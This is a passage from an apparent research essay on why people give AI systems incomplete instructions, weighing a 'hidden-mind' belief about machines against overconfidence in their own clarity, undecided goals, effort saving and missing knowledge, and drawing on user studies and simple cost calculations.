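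A more recent paper, *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language* (Pickering, Williams and colleagues, 2025), reports two studies that appear to show people telling a machine less. Both recruited people online to describe small tasks, such as adding up the positive numbers in a list. In the first, 242 people worked in pairs, and one member of each pair rewrote a deliberately wordy task description for the other. In the second, 95 people described tasks to GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

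The researchers examined 100 descriptions from each study. Of those written for a person, 45 contained all the information the reader needed, compared with 22 of those written for GPT-4. This difference can't be attributed to the reader, because the tasks in the second study were also harder. Each took several steps of reasoning and had at least one special case. The participants also learned about them mainly from pictures, whereas those in the first study read text. The researchers thought the pictures might explain why the goal was unclear in 23 of the descriptions for GPT-4 and in only 2 of those for people.

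Miller suspected that students omitted more in the harder jobs either because they had trouble expressing a solution or because they hadn't fully worked one out, but left open which. The first study by Pickering and colleagues is more useful for this question, because both members of each pair answered four test questions about every task. The writers, who had read the original description, got only 66% right. For each additional question a writer got right, the reader got about 0.3 more right on average, after allowing for the task and for other differences between participants. So some descriptions were probably incomplete because the writer had not understood the task.

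Readers also got an average of 0.43 more of the four questions right when the writer was a programmer, even after accounting for the writer's own score. Programmers may have learned to put more of what they know into words, but people who are good at explaining procedures may also be more likely to take up programming.

Human readers of these descriptions answered 52% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered 60% correctly from the same descriptions. Even when a description contained none of the necessary information, GPT-4 averaged nearly two correct answers out of four. Guessing explains part of this, because several tasks had only two possible answers. Still, writers have little reason to add detail if their vague instructions often get correct results.

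Omissions can also help a human reader. *Human Tutorial Instruction in the Raw* (Gil, 2015), a survey of how people teach procedures, describes ordinary instruction as full of omissions, oversights and errors. That is a fair description for someone building a computer system that has to learn from such instruction, which is Gil's subject. But Gil also describes work by Dixon and colleagues comparing "remove the diffuser and then unscrew the lightbulb" with "with the diffuser off, unscrew the lightbulb". Readers took an action to be important if it had its own explicit instruction, and to be a minor detail if the writer only implied it. Readers who knew the subject well relied less on this cue. A writer who gives every obvious step its own line may therefore make it harder for a beginner to see which steps matter.

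Leaving things out is a normal and often efficient way to instruct people, as it was for the professionals in Petridis and colleagues' study when they wrote for a colleague. An omission suggests a false belief about a machine only if the writer would have given the same information to a person who lacked it. An office manager who types "clear out the old client files" to an agent may have used the same words with an assistant who had worked there for ten years and knew which drive was full and how long the firm keeps its records. To learn whether the manager overestimates the agent, a researcher would have to see what the manager would tell a new assistant.

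## Other reasons an instruction comes out incomplete

If the office manager would give a new human assistant the same six words, something other than a false belief about machines must explain what they leave out. The manager may think the request is clear, not have decided which files should go, prefer to type six words and fix any mistakes afterwards, or not know what the firm has to keep. Each of these explanations predicts at least one thing that the hidden-mind belief doesn't.

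### Overestimating one's own clarity

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, the tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, predicted that listeners would succeed half the time. The listeners, who heard only knocking, named 3 songs out of 120.

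Psychologists have named two errors of this kind. The *curse of knowledge* is the difficulty people have in setting aside what they know when judging what others know. The *illusion of transparency* is the tendency to overestimate how obvious one's meaning is to others.

Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly measured the illusion in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). Speakers read aloud sentences they already knew were ambiguous, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and tried to convey one of the two meanings. The university's account by Schonwlad, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that the 40 listeners misunderstood 39% of the time and gives error rates for the speakers of 46% and 12%. These figures fit together only if speakers thought they had succeeded with 46% of the sentences that listeners misunderstood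 and failed with 12% of those that listeners understood. On that reading, speakers thought they had been understood about 72% of the time, but they were understood only 61% of the time.

In a second experiment, other people learned what each speaker meant and then listened to the recordings. They did not systematically overestimate how well the listeners understood. This counts against the curse of knowledge as an explanation, because these observers knew as much as the speakers did. Keysar's explanation was that the mental effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to notice how unclear they are. If that is also true of writing, a colleague who knows what the manager wants should be better than the manager at spotting what the six words leave out.

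The illusion persists when the listener doesn't know the language. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), 120 native Mandarin speakers each said 12 ambiguous phrases aloud, trying to convey one of four listed meanings. "What have you been up to?", for example, could be an accusation of infidelity or a friendly question. The listeners were 120 Chinese people, who sat back to back with the speakers, and 120 Americans who knew no Chinese and heard recordings. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

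| Listeners | Speakers expected them to understand | Listeners thought they understood | Listeners understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 70% | 85% | 44% |
| Americans with no Chinese | 50% | 65% | 35% |

The speakers did take the listener into account, lowering their estimate by 20 points for the Americans when the actual drop was 9 points, but their estimate was still 15 points too high. Somebody who held only the hidden-mind belief should stop expecting success on learning that the listener can't follow, whereas somebody under an illusion of transparency accepts the warning and still thinks this particular message is clear.

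These experiments measure how people judge their own clarity more than what they leave out. The speakers had to use the words on the card, so they couldn't add details. They could also use tone of voice, which a typed instruction doesn't carry. The same paper describes a hospital study that provides better evidence on omissions. When medical interns handed over their patients at the end of a shift, the departing and incoming interns considered different points most important for 60% of patients, though both thought the handover had gone well.

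In conversation, people catch many such failures. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026), a review of nine fields, cites a finding that people stop to correct or check something about once every 1.4 minutes, and evidence that they do this less when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. The same overconfidence may therefore do more damage in an instruction to a machine, even if it doesn't come from a belief about machines.

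Familiarity seems to make the illusion worse. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* cites earlier work in which people overestimated their success more with close friends. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian listeners overestimated their understanding more when they heard Spanish than when they heard a distant variety of Chinese. An AI system's fluent English might have a similar effect on the people instructing it, though none of these experiments tested communication with machines.

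Some users hold the opposite of the hidden-mind belief and expect less of an AI system than of a person, but their instructions can still be incomplete. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), in which computer science students worked with human and AI tutors, seven participants said they were more explicit with the AI because they expected the human to infer more. But writing more doesn't guarantee that a student includes the detail that matters, and the effort to be explicit may make the student more confident of having included it.

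### Not having decided what to ask for

Almost forty years after naming the superbug, Pea returned to the subject in a paper about language models. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) starts from a well-known model by Donald Norman that divides the use of a device into seven stages, from setting a goal to judging the result. Designers have mostly taken the second stage, forming an intention, for granted. For example, someone who clicks the "Bold" button has already decided to make the text bold, so the designer doesn't need to ask why. A text box that accepts any request doesn't help users work out what they intend to do.

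Their example is a user who types "Write a toast for Taylor". A fuller request would mention that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, that the toast should last five minutes, and that it should be funny and wish Taylor well on the golf course. The user may not have realized yet that the toast needs these details. People often discover what a toast needs by planning it, and asking a model to write it lets them skip the planning.

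The *gulf of envisioning* is the distance between a user's first vague aim and a request that anticipates what the model needs and can do. Subramonyam and colleagues divide it into three gaps:

- In the *capability gap*, the user hasn't worked out how to do the task, such as what to keep when cutting two pages to one.
- In the *instruction gap*, the user has trouble expressing an intention in words that get the wanted result.
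- In the *intentionality gap*, the user has no clear idea of what the result should be like, and so no standard to judge it by.

The paper builds a theory from earlier research on writing, design and problem solving, but does not test it with an experiment. Other researchers have watched people discover what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants had to write criteria for grading a language model's outputs, but they needed to grade some outputs to find out what their criteria were. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Several added criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't imagined.

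How much people can say in advance depends partly on what they know. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that experts in a subject could write detailed criteria from the request alone, and recommends that lay users develop theirs while looking at outputs. But experts don't always start with a settled aim. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how people who use AI for mathematical discovery repeatedly revise the problem itself as they learn what the system does with it.

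*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes unstated from unformed intent. Let *I* be the set of things the user currently knows they want, and let *R* be the set of more specific wants that the user would recognize but can't yet name. Someone who wants a poem about an animal might have "a pet" in *R*. If the model writes about a dog, the user realizes that the animal should be a pet, and "a pet" moves from *R* to *I*. A more specific want, "a cat", then enters *R*. The user can ask only for what is already in *I*, so asking them "What type of pet?" at this point gets a vague answer at best.

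The researchers built simulated users on this plan and tested two small language models, Qwen and Llama, with them. When told to help users discover what they wanted, Qwen offered concrete options, and the share of hidden wants it brought out in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Llama mainly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its share in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%.

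The design partly guarantees this result, because the researchers programmed the simulated users to be unable to name what they hadn't discovered. In a more informative test, 75 real people completed writing tasks faster and were more satisfied when they used a model trained to help users discover what they want. But concrete options also help people who already know exactly what they want, since choosing an option takes less work than describing one.

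The simulation also assumes that people never drop a want once they have found it. But participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* reinterpreted their existing criteria to fit what the model tended to produce. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* asks whether changes like these reflect what people care about or only the outputs they happened to see. If the outputs created the wants, even the most careful user could not have included them in an earlier instruction. That is one reason some researchers treat unformed intent as the system's problem.

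A direct question distinguishes indecision from the hidden-mind belief. A manager who assumed the agent knew which clients counted as old can answer "How old?" immediately, perhaps with some surprise, while one who never decided on a cutoff has to stop and think, and may need to see a list of the files first.

### Saving effort

Users may also know perfectly well that a request is incomplete and send it anyway. Suppose the manager wants an agent to draft a letter. A full request takes six minutes to write, and a short one takes one minute. The agent gets the letter wrong 40% of the time after a short request and 10% of the time after a full one. Reading a bad letter and getting it corrected takes another five minutes. On average:

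- The short request costs 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 minutes.
- The full request costs 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5 minutes.

The short request fails four times as often but still takes less than half the time. A short request saves time overall if the extra chance of a mistake, multiplied by the time lost to a mistake, is less than the time saved in writing. Here the extra mistakes add an average of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes, while the shorter request saves 5 minutes of writing.

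Suppose the writing times and chances of a mistake stay the same, but the manager asks the agent to delete files and the harness erases them permanently. Getting copies of lost records from clients and the bank takes ten hours, or 600 minutes.

- The short request costs 1 + 0.4 × 600 = 241 minutes.
- The full request costs 6 + 0.1 × 600 = 66 minutes.

The full request is still the better choice with a much better agent. If the agent makes a mistake after 3% of short requests and 1% of full ones, the short request takes 19 minutes on average and the full request 12. The short request saves time only if it raises the chance of a mistake by less than 5/600, or about 0.8 percentage points. Some records are also impossible to replace, so there is no correction time to include in the calculation. If the harness moves deleted files to a recoverable bin instead, a mistake again takes only a few minutes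 to fix, and the short request is the sensible choice, provided the manager notices the mistake in time.

The effort-saving argument has good support where mistakes are easy to fix. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, gave an AI coding agent five software bugs to fix and varied the descriptions. The fullest description had eight sections, and one of the shortest kept only a header and a "user story", a brief account of what a user needs and why. The short version raised the agent's running cost by 29.7% and its number of steps by 16.4%, but had no clear effect on how often it fixed the bug.

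An average run cost about 12 to 56 cents, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do, so the increase was roughly 3 to 17 cents. For nearly everyone, the time needed to write the other six sections is worth more than that. On one of the five bugs, though, the short version more than doubled the cost. The agent fixed four of the five at least 98% of the time, which left little room for a worse description to lower the success rate, and a bad fix in a test environment destroys nothing of value.

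An instruction that takes little effort to write can still be informative. At the model's lowest reasoning setting, the cheapest description for four of the five bugs was the raw output of a failing test, which an engineer can paste in seconds.

People appear to weigh effort against risk. Participants in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) could change an AI system's plan by editing it themselves or by typing a comment, which made the model rewrite the whole plan. They considered editing safer but more work. Commenting was easy, but they likened it to "rolling a dice". A typical user made broad changes with comments and then made small repairs by hand.

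Correcting an AI over several turns can fall short of the intended result even when nothing irreversible happens. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation*, Virdi and Pu (2026) asked people to get a language model to reproduce a simple web-page layout by describing it over several turns. The six people whose sessions they analyzed wrote an average of 214 characters per instruction. When the language model Claude gave the instructions instead, it averaged over 700 and described nearly the whole layout in its first message. The human sessions ended with a score of 0.749 for similarity to the target, compared with about 0.930 for Claude's.

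More than half of the human turns only adjusted what was already there, and these turns accounted for 8.5% of the improvement. Working in small steps was not itself the problem, because when the researchers limited Claude to four elements per instruction, it needed more turns but still reached about 0.930. The people fell behind mainly on the proportions of the boxes, which are hard to put into words, and they worked under a time limit.

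Giving an incomplete instruction and correcting the result has two further drawbacks. Subramonyam and colleagues point out that people tend to fixate on the first draft they see and make small improvements to it, when a different approach would have served them better. Petridis and colleagues note that trial and error becomes impractical if an agent works for hours or days before showing anything.

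A user who keeps requests short to save effort should write more when a mistake would be serious, but users who think the machine already understands have no reason to, because they think a longer message would only repeat what it knows. Both causes can affect the same request, because a user deciding whether a short request is enough has to estimate how often the agent will get it wrong, and the hidden-mind belief makes that estimate too low. For example, a manager who puts the chance of a wrong deletion at one in a thousand, when it is really one in thirty, can reason correctly from that estimate and still lose the records.

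### Lacking the words or the knowledge

Beginners who fail to get working code from a language model often blame their vocabulary. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the problem is vocabulary or information missing from the prompts.

The study used 1,749 prompts written by 80 students who had taken a single programming course. Each student saw a function's name, its inputs and three to five examples of correct results, and then described in words what the function should do. A language model wrote code from the name, the inputs and the description, without seeing the examples. If the code failed, the student could revise the description or give up.

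One task was to calculate a grocery bill with sales tax. A student correctly explained how to multiply prices by quantities, add the results and apply the tax. The code failed because the exact answer to the first example is 15.4401, but the expected result was 15.44. The student then added a sentence about rounding to two decimal places, and the new code passed.

To test whether vocabulary mattered, the researchers took 953 of the prompts and swapped technical terms for other words that students use, and vice versa, changing nothing else. They tried 65 substitutions and had two versions of the Llama model write code from the prompts before and after each change. Most differences were small, and correcting students' terms brought no reliable improvement. Some wrong terms did make the results worse, such as "set" for a list, because a set is a different kind of data, or "print" for a function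 that should return a value.

To test the role of information, experienced teachers listed the "clues" each task required, usually between three and six, and checked which ones the students had supplied. A student's last prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing.

The experiment on wording is stronger evidence than the comparison of clues, because the researchers changed the words themselves. The comparison is a correlation, and better students may include more clues and also write better prompts in other ways. The teachers also compiled the clues partly from prompts that had worked, so some correlation with success was likely. On the other hand, the 40% is probably too high. Some of those prompts passed only because the student had written the answers to the examples into the description, and in others the function's name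 supplied the missing clue.

After a failure, some students revised their prompt only to get a wrong result they had already seen. These students eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those who never did this. Their prompts usually lacked a piece of information the model needed, but about three-quarters of their revisions only reworked information that was already there. That is reasonable if you believe you have already told the model everything it needs.

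*Substance Beats Style* therefore suggests that vocabulary is not the main cause, at least for beginners' code prompts, but it does not explain why the information was missing. The student with the grocery bill knew about rounding, since the second prompt mentioned it. The student may have expected the model to know that bills are rounded to the nearest cent, which would be the hidden-mind belief. Alternatively, the student may have overlooked the rounding or thought that the model could see the examples.

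Vocabulary could matter more in other settings. Someone who doesn't know what a program calls a feature may be unable to ask for it. The people in Virdi and Pu's experiment knew exactly what the target looked like but struggled to describe its proportions.

Missing knowledge of the subject is harder to make up for. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave eight people with little experience of machine learning a program meant to predict who had a high income. The researchers had planted three problems in it, and participants could use ChatGPT to repair them. How well the repaired program worked was closely related to participants' scores on a short machine learning quiz taken beforehand (a correlation of 0.93), but not to how experienced they said they were. With only eight people, the exact figure is unreliable.

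Participants who asked open questions such as "What is wrong with this code?" generally did worse than those who asked about something specific. But a specific question also went wrong if the idea behind it was mistaken. One participant asked for code to put the data on a common scale, which that type of model doesn't need, and ChatGPT supplied it. The request was clear, but the participant had misjudged the problem. They could not have asked for the right repair, whatever they believed about ChatGPT's ability to understand them.

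Ignorance and indecision can look alike, because in both cases the user has no good answer to a clarifying question. Someone else can supply the answer only if the problem is ignorance. A new manager who has never heard of the seven-year rule can't state it, but an accountant can, and so can an agent that finds the firm's policy. If the manager hasn't decided whether to keep a favorite client's letters, nobody can look up the answer. If ignorance is the cause, the same person should also write full instructions in their own field and incomplete ones outside it, whether the reader is a person or a machine.

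### What a warning would reveal

Telling users that a system cannot guess is an obvious way to test for the hidden-mind belief, but the greater precision that Galotti and Ganong found has two possible explanations. The warning could have corrected a false belief, or it could have persuaded people who were saving effort that a short request was likely to fail. Making the consequences of a mistake more serious, without saying anything about the system, would help to separate the two, since only people who were saving effort would have a reason to respond.

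| Cause | Likely response to "this system cannot guess" | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-mind belief | Adds what the machine was supposed to work out | An accurate account of what the system can and can't infer |
| Overestimating one's own clarity | Agrees, adds a little and still thinks the request is clear | A restatement of the request by its reader, before any action |
| Not having decided | Adds little, or makes a hasty choice | Drafts and options to react to |
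| Saving effort | Writes more only if a mistake now seems likely or expensive enough | Cheap ways to undo mistakes, and a demand for detail before anything irreversible |
| Lacking words or knowledge | Writes more, but without the missing facts | Examples, reference documents or an expert's help |

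## What users now believe about AI, and when they are right

For the hidden-mind belief to spoil a result, several things have to be true at once. Set out as an argument, they are:

1. The user believes that the system will work out what they mean.
2. Because of this belief, the user leaves out something that matters.
3. The system does not fill the gap correctly, whether by inference, by asking or by luck.
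4. So the result is wrong.

The third premise always held with Pascal, so on this point beginners only had to learn that the machine does not fill gaps in their instructions.

Current AI models fill many of the gaps that users leave in their instructions. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) gives a rough idea of how fast this has changed. Potts and Sudhof used WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they typed. They took 2,000 requests from 2023 and 2024, each the only message its user had sent in that conversation, and had four models from 2025 and early 2026 answer them again. The original answers failed 41.7% of the time, and the newer models' answers failed less than 10% of the time. The requests were the same, so the improvement came from the models.

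Better guesses about what users want explain only part of this, since newer models also get more facts right. The researchers had language models label each answer. The models labeled 15.8% of the original answers as resting on an unstated assumption, and still 10.0% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of answers that delivered more than the user asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%.

The labels also miss some failures caused by what users left out, because the labeling models were given only the conversation. If a manager asked which files to delete and never mentioned the seven-year rule, an answer that broke the rule would look like a success. The newer models' failure rate therefore probably undercounts failures caused by omissions.

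### Trusting the system by the right amount

When a system can fill some gaps in an instruction but not others, the belief that "it will work out what I mean" is sometimes true. Users then need to be *calibrated*, meaning that their confidence matches how often the system succeeds. If a calibrated user is 90% sure that the system will correctly fill each of a hundred gaps, it will correctly fill about 90 of them.

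The more time a wrong guess would waste, the more confident a user needs to be that the system will guess correctly before leaving a point out of a request. If stating the point takes *c* minutes and a wrong guess wastes *L* minutes, leaving it out saves time on average only if the system's chance of guessing correctly is above 1 − *c*/*L*.

- The manager wants a letter to fit on one page. Saying so takes 0.2 minutes and shortening a long letter takes 2, so the manager should leave it out only if the agent has a better than 90% chance of keeping to one page anyway.
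- The manager wants to keep client records for seven years. Saying so takes half a minute and replacing lost records takes 600, so the agent's chance would have to be above 99.9%.

Poor calibration leads to a wrong decision only when the threshold lies between the user's estimate and the truth. Suppose the manager puts the agent's chance of getting it right at 95% in both cases, and the real figure is 80%. The manager wrongly leaves out the page limit, but this wastes only 12 seconds on average. The manager still states the seven-year rule, because 95% is far too low to justify omitting it, so the overconfidence does no harm there. The manager would omit the rule only after feeling almost certain that the agent would get it right, or without ever considering that it might not. The hidden-mind belief is most dangerous when the user assumes the agent will understand and never estimates the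 chance that it will.

Users can also trust the system too little. If the manager thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent will keep to an unstated page limit, when the chance is really 95%, they will probably waste a few seconds spelling it out. But a user who distrusts the agent on every point will write pages of instructions, which can rule out a better method the user hadn't thought of.

Users can also be right on average and wrong about nearly every gap in their instructions. A manager who trusts an agent 80% on everything is too doubtful that it will put a greeting on a business letter and much too confident that it knows which drive is full. Users are right to expect understanding when they want what most people want or when the agent can read the missing fact somewhere, but not when the fact exists only in their own heads.

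### Whether users expect AI to understand them

In the opinion piece about the jewelry maker, Voloshin claims that people normally account for what a listener knows but stop doing so with AI, which they treat as an oracle that understands their business. He offers no data. Petridis and colleagues compared what professionals wrote for a colleague with what they wrote for an AI system, and found nearly the opposite.

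The 16 participants each picked a project that would take a new team member several months, such as designing a script-writing assistant or planning a home renovation. They had 20 minutes to write for the AI and 20 minutes to write for the colleague, and the researchers varied which came first. Participants knew that the AI was competent, ran on the latest models and could search the internet and run code, but they still wrote about twice as much for it, an average of 346 words compared with 175 for the colleague.

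Participants expected the AI to be what the researchers call a "literal executor", following the letter of an instruction and missing its spirit. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. So participants told the AI what to produce, which sources to consult and when to stop and check in. One demanded a daily report and then added that the AI should otherwise feel free to explore, which nobody told a colleague because they assumed a colleague already had that freedom.

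This stated belief is the opposite of believing that the machine has a hidden mind. Nobody ran the specifications, so it is unknown whether the belief is mistaken. The specifications were too prescriptive only if shorter ones would have worked as well.

Participants wrote more for the AI partly out of distrust, but also because they thought of a colleague's attention as scarce and an AI's as almost unlimited. One said they would never hand a person 5,000 files at once. They might have written less for the colleague even if they had thought both equally good at inferring what they wanted.

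I find it more telling that participants said both of their specifications felt complete, even though 346 words is very little for several months of work, even allowing for the time limit. People can describe AI as literal-minded and still leave it to work out most of a project.

The participants were also unusual because they all worked at the researchers' own institution and had long experience with AI tools that run for minutes or hours. The researchers chose early adopters because the problems they meet now may reach everyone else later. But early adopters are a poor guide to what most people believe today, and some of the participants' distrust may have come from models that had already gone out of date.

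The evidence on less experienced users is more mixed. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied people without AI expertise as they tried to write instructions for a recipe chatbot. The participants carried over expectations from instructing people, avoided testing their prompts systematically, and quickly decided from a few results what the model could or couldn't do. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the habit of writing to them as one would to a person doesn't depend on the model.

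Beginning programmers of the same period mostly denied that the machine understood anything. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) asked 120 students who had taken one programming course to describe small functions to Codex, an early code-writing model that the interface called "Charlie". Each student got eight problems, shown as inputs and correct outputs, and software tested the resulting code. Only 24% of attempts succeeded, though students eventually solved 57% of the problems. One student needed 32 attempts to solve one problem.

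When the researchers asked how Charlie worked, the most common answer, from 46 students, was that it looked for keywords. Sixteen of them imagined something like a dictionary, in which each keyword called up a piece of code. Such a machine would not understand what anyone meant. But when the researchers asked what had gone wrong, the most common complaint was that Charlie didn't understand them, and 23 students said it had failed to understand good descriptions. One student who had put things in the best way they could think of "had no idea where to go from there".

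The students may have described the machine as a lookup table when asked about it, but written to it as if it were a person the rest of the time. That would be consistent with a conversational default. But people say "it doesn't understand me" about all sorts of software, and naming the model Charlie encourages it. The complaint was also sometimes accurate. On eight occasions a student reran a failed prompt unchanged and got a correct program, so the description had been good enough the first time.

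Newer interviews support this. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people at a university use Microsoft's Copilot to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and to plan a day out. Most of them thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarized its results. They complained that it wasn't personalized to them as TikTok was, so they had to type in every detail. When an answer missed the point, they often blamed their own prompt. But some said they wrote to it as if a person were sitting in front of them.

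Seymour and colleagues also review experiments in which people tended to overestimate AI agents' abilities, except for those who saw a system fail early on, who then underestimated it. How accurately users judge a system may therefore depend a good deal on the first few things they happen to ask it.

Users can also make the same omissions because they wrongly believe the model already has the information. Studies summarized in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) suggest that novices misjudge which information a model can access. Someone who thinks the model can see a file will not describe its contents. They would do the same with a human colleague who they thought had the file open, so the omission does not require a belief that the model has special insight.

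What people type to an AI may be better evidence of their beliefs about it than what they say. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Show or Tell?*, split each of 211,414 requests from the WildChat logs into the task, the supporting context, any role the user assigned to the model and the leftover framing, such as "can you help me to". They compared these with requests that Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange made to each other. The requests to the chatbot contained much less framing, and it was less varied. This remained true even without bare commands such as "Write an article about jogging."

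So people write to a chatbot a little differently than they write to strangers online. But framing is mostly politeness, and adding "please" doesn't specify the jogging article any better. The comparison shows that users drop courtesies with a machine, but not whether they also drop facts it needs.

The change over time is more relevant. Zhu and colleagues compared each regular user's first request with their twentieth, and found that bare requests became less common and requests with context more common. This would happen if users gradually learned that they had to tell the chatbot what it needed to know. But "context" here includes any text a user pastes in, such as an article to summarize, so these users may instead have moved on to tasks that involve pasted text.

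Few of the people in these studies would say that AI knows what they mean. If the hidden-mind belief is common among them, it is as a habit of writing instructions as if AI knew. None of the studies asked ordinary users of current agents, who have seen AI guess what they mean far better than Codex did.

### Whether the belief makes people write less

If the belief causes people to leave things out, changing the belief should change what they write. No experiment appears to have tested this with a language model by changing only how well users think it understands their intent and then counting what they omit.

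Some experiments test only part of the link between what people believe about an AI and how they instruct it. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) tested a made-up browser assistant for the discussion site Reddit, giving some participants a version with one function and others a version with three. It measured how intelligent, humanlike and trustworthy the assistant seemed, but not how people worded instructions to it. Galotti and Ganong did measure instructions, and found that people became more precise after learning how limited their reader was, but that study is from 1985 and its result has more than one explanation.

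The comparison of professionals writing for a colleague and for an AI is closer to a test of the argument. They wrote twice as much for the reader they thought less able to infer their meaning, as the argument predicts. But changing the reader also changed how much they worried about wasting the reader's time and how much expertise they could assume.

Interviews suggest that people's beliefs about AI do shape how they instruct it, though often these aren't beliefs about anything like a hidden mind. In Seymour and colleagues' study, people who thought that detailed prompts produce detailed answers were as descriptive as possible. Others thought that Copilot missed details in long prompts, so they split a task into several short prompts. Both groups gave these reasons only when asked, so they may have come up with them afterwards to justify a habit.

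Underestimating the machine can also lead people to write incomplete instructions. Students who thought that Charlie matched keywords focused on sounding like programmers. One student forgot to say that the function should return something. When they added that it "returned" something, the code improved, and they took this as proof that Charlie was looking for the right words. But the new prompt also contained a fact that the old one lacked. Lucchetti and colleagues' experiment on wording suggests that the missing fact usually matters more than the term. Students who believe that Charlie matches keywords may keep changing words instead of adding the missing information.

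People can also write better instructions without changing what they believe. Seymour and colleagues describe an experiment by Brachman and colleagues, who explained to some users of a natural-language system how it processed their input, and showed others how earlier users had worded successful requests. The examples led people to edit their requests more and complete tasks more successfully. Neither approach much improved their understanding of the system. A fuller instruction is therefore poor evidence that its writer has given up a false belief.

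A better test would give everyone the same model and the same tasks, and vary only a short demonstration beforehand. One group would watch the model correctly fill in several details missing from its instructions, and the other would watch it get similar details wrong. The researchers would then count the necessary facts in each person's instructions and, for every missing fact, ask how likely the person had thought the model was to get it right. The answers would separate people who were relying on the model ("95%") from people who, whatever they believe about AI, had not considered the fact at all ("I never thought of that").

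### Why the belief lasts

Short requests often work, which gives users good reason to keep sending them. Pickering and colleagues found that GPT-4 could make better use of people's incomplete descriptions than human readers could. Anyone who got results like that would be right to conclude that they needn't spell everything out, but they could easily overestimate how much they can leave out.

A chatbot also lacks the error message that stops an invalid program. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) studied people who asked an AI assistant for help with software. Some thought the assistant worked like a search engine and didn't seem to realize that their wording affected the quality of the answer. One found wording prompts easy because the assistant "was accepting anything I typed". Participants also dismissed the advice on writing prompts as unnecessary because they could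 make progress faster by trying things.

That approach works only if users notice when an answer is wrong. In their main analysis, Potts and Sudhof looked for failures in 100,000 English-language conversations from the WildChat logs. Three language models marked signs of trouble in each conversation, such as a user expressing frustration. One of the models then used these marks to decide whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had signaled a problem. By this method, 63% of the conversations contained a failure. Of those failures, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem, 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed.

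The researchers sorted the invisible failures into types. In a "silent mismatch", one of the most common types, the system pursues a different goal from the one the user had in mind, but the answer is plausible enough that nobody remarks on it. The hidden-mind belief would produce this failure when the system guesses wrong. In a "confidence trap", the system states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

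The share of failures that users didn't notice is probably lower than 79%, though we can't tell from these logs by how much. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves, and a person who leaves may know that the answer was useless. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%.

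More direct evidence comes from people judging a model's work. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, found that 32 beginning programmers struggled to understand model-written code and to tell whether it was correct. Nguyen and colleagues' students had software to test the code for them, but of the nearly 600 programs they called correct, about 50 had failed at least one test. The manager with the deleted files is worse off, because no software tests whether an agent has respected a rule that nobody mentioned.

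Better models fail less often, so users have fewer chances to learn from failures. Suppose a user notices half of all failures. With a system that fails on 40 requests in 100, they notice 20 failures and think it works 80% of the time, when it actually works 60% of the time. With a system that fails on 10, they notice 5 and think it works 95% of the time, when it actually works 90% of the time. The second estimate is more accurate, but the user has only five examples to learn what kinds of gaps the system fills badly, and for something like the seven-year rule even a small overestimate can matter. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer the old requests, most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

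Experienced users may do better. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) rated how skillfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 conversations. Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent. Part of this gap comes from how fluency was rated, because accepting answers passively lowered a user's score and also makes a failure invisible. They also remark that people tend to assume a system that uses language so fluently will converse as a human does, and that experts soon learn otherwise. But they measured users' behavior in the logs, not their assumptions.

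Petridis and colleagues expect that as people gain trust in AI, they will replace detailed orders with the general aims they now give a colleague. That is reasonable if the AI deserves the trust. But users can base their trust only on the failures they know about, so they are likely to do this too soon on tasks where mistakes take longest to discover. For example, a manager will notice a clumsy letter the same afternoon, but may not discover that a client record was deleted until an auditor asks for it.

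## Which omissions do the most damage

The damage from an omission depends on how likely the agent is to fill the gap wrongly and how much harm the mistake would do. A gap the agent usually fills correctly can therefore be more dangerous than the one it most often gets wrong, if a mistake on the first would lose a firm's records and a mistake on the second would waste a few minutes.

### Readings, probabilities and costs

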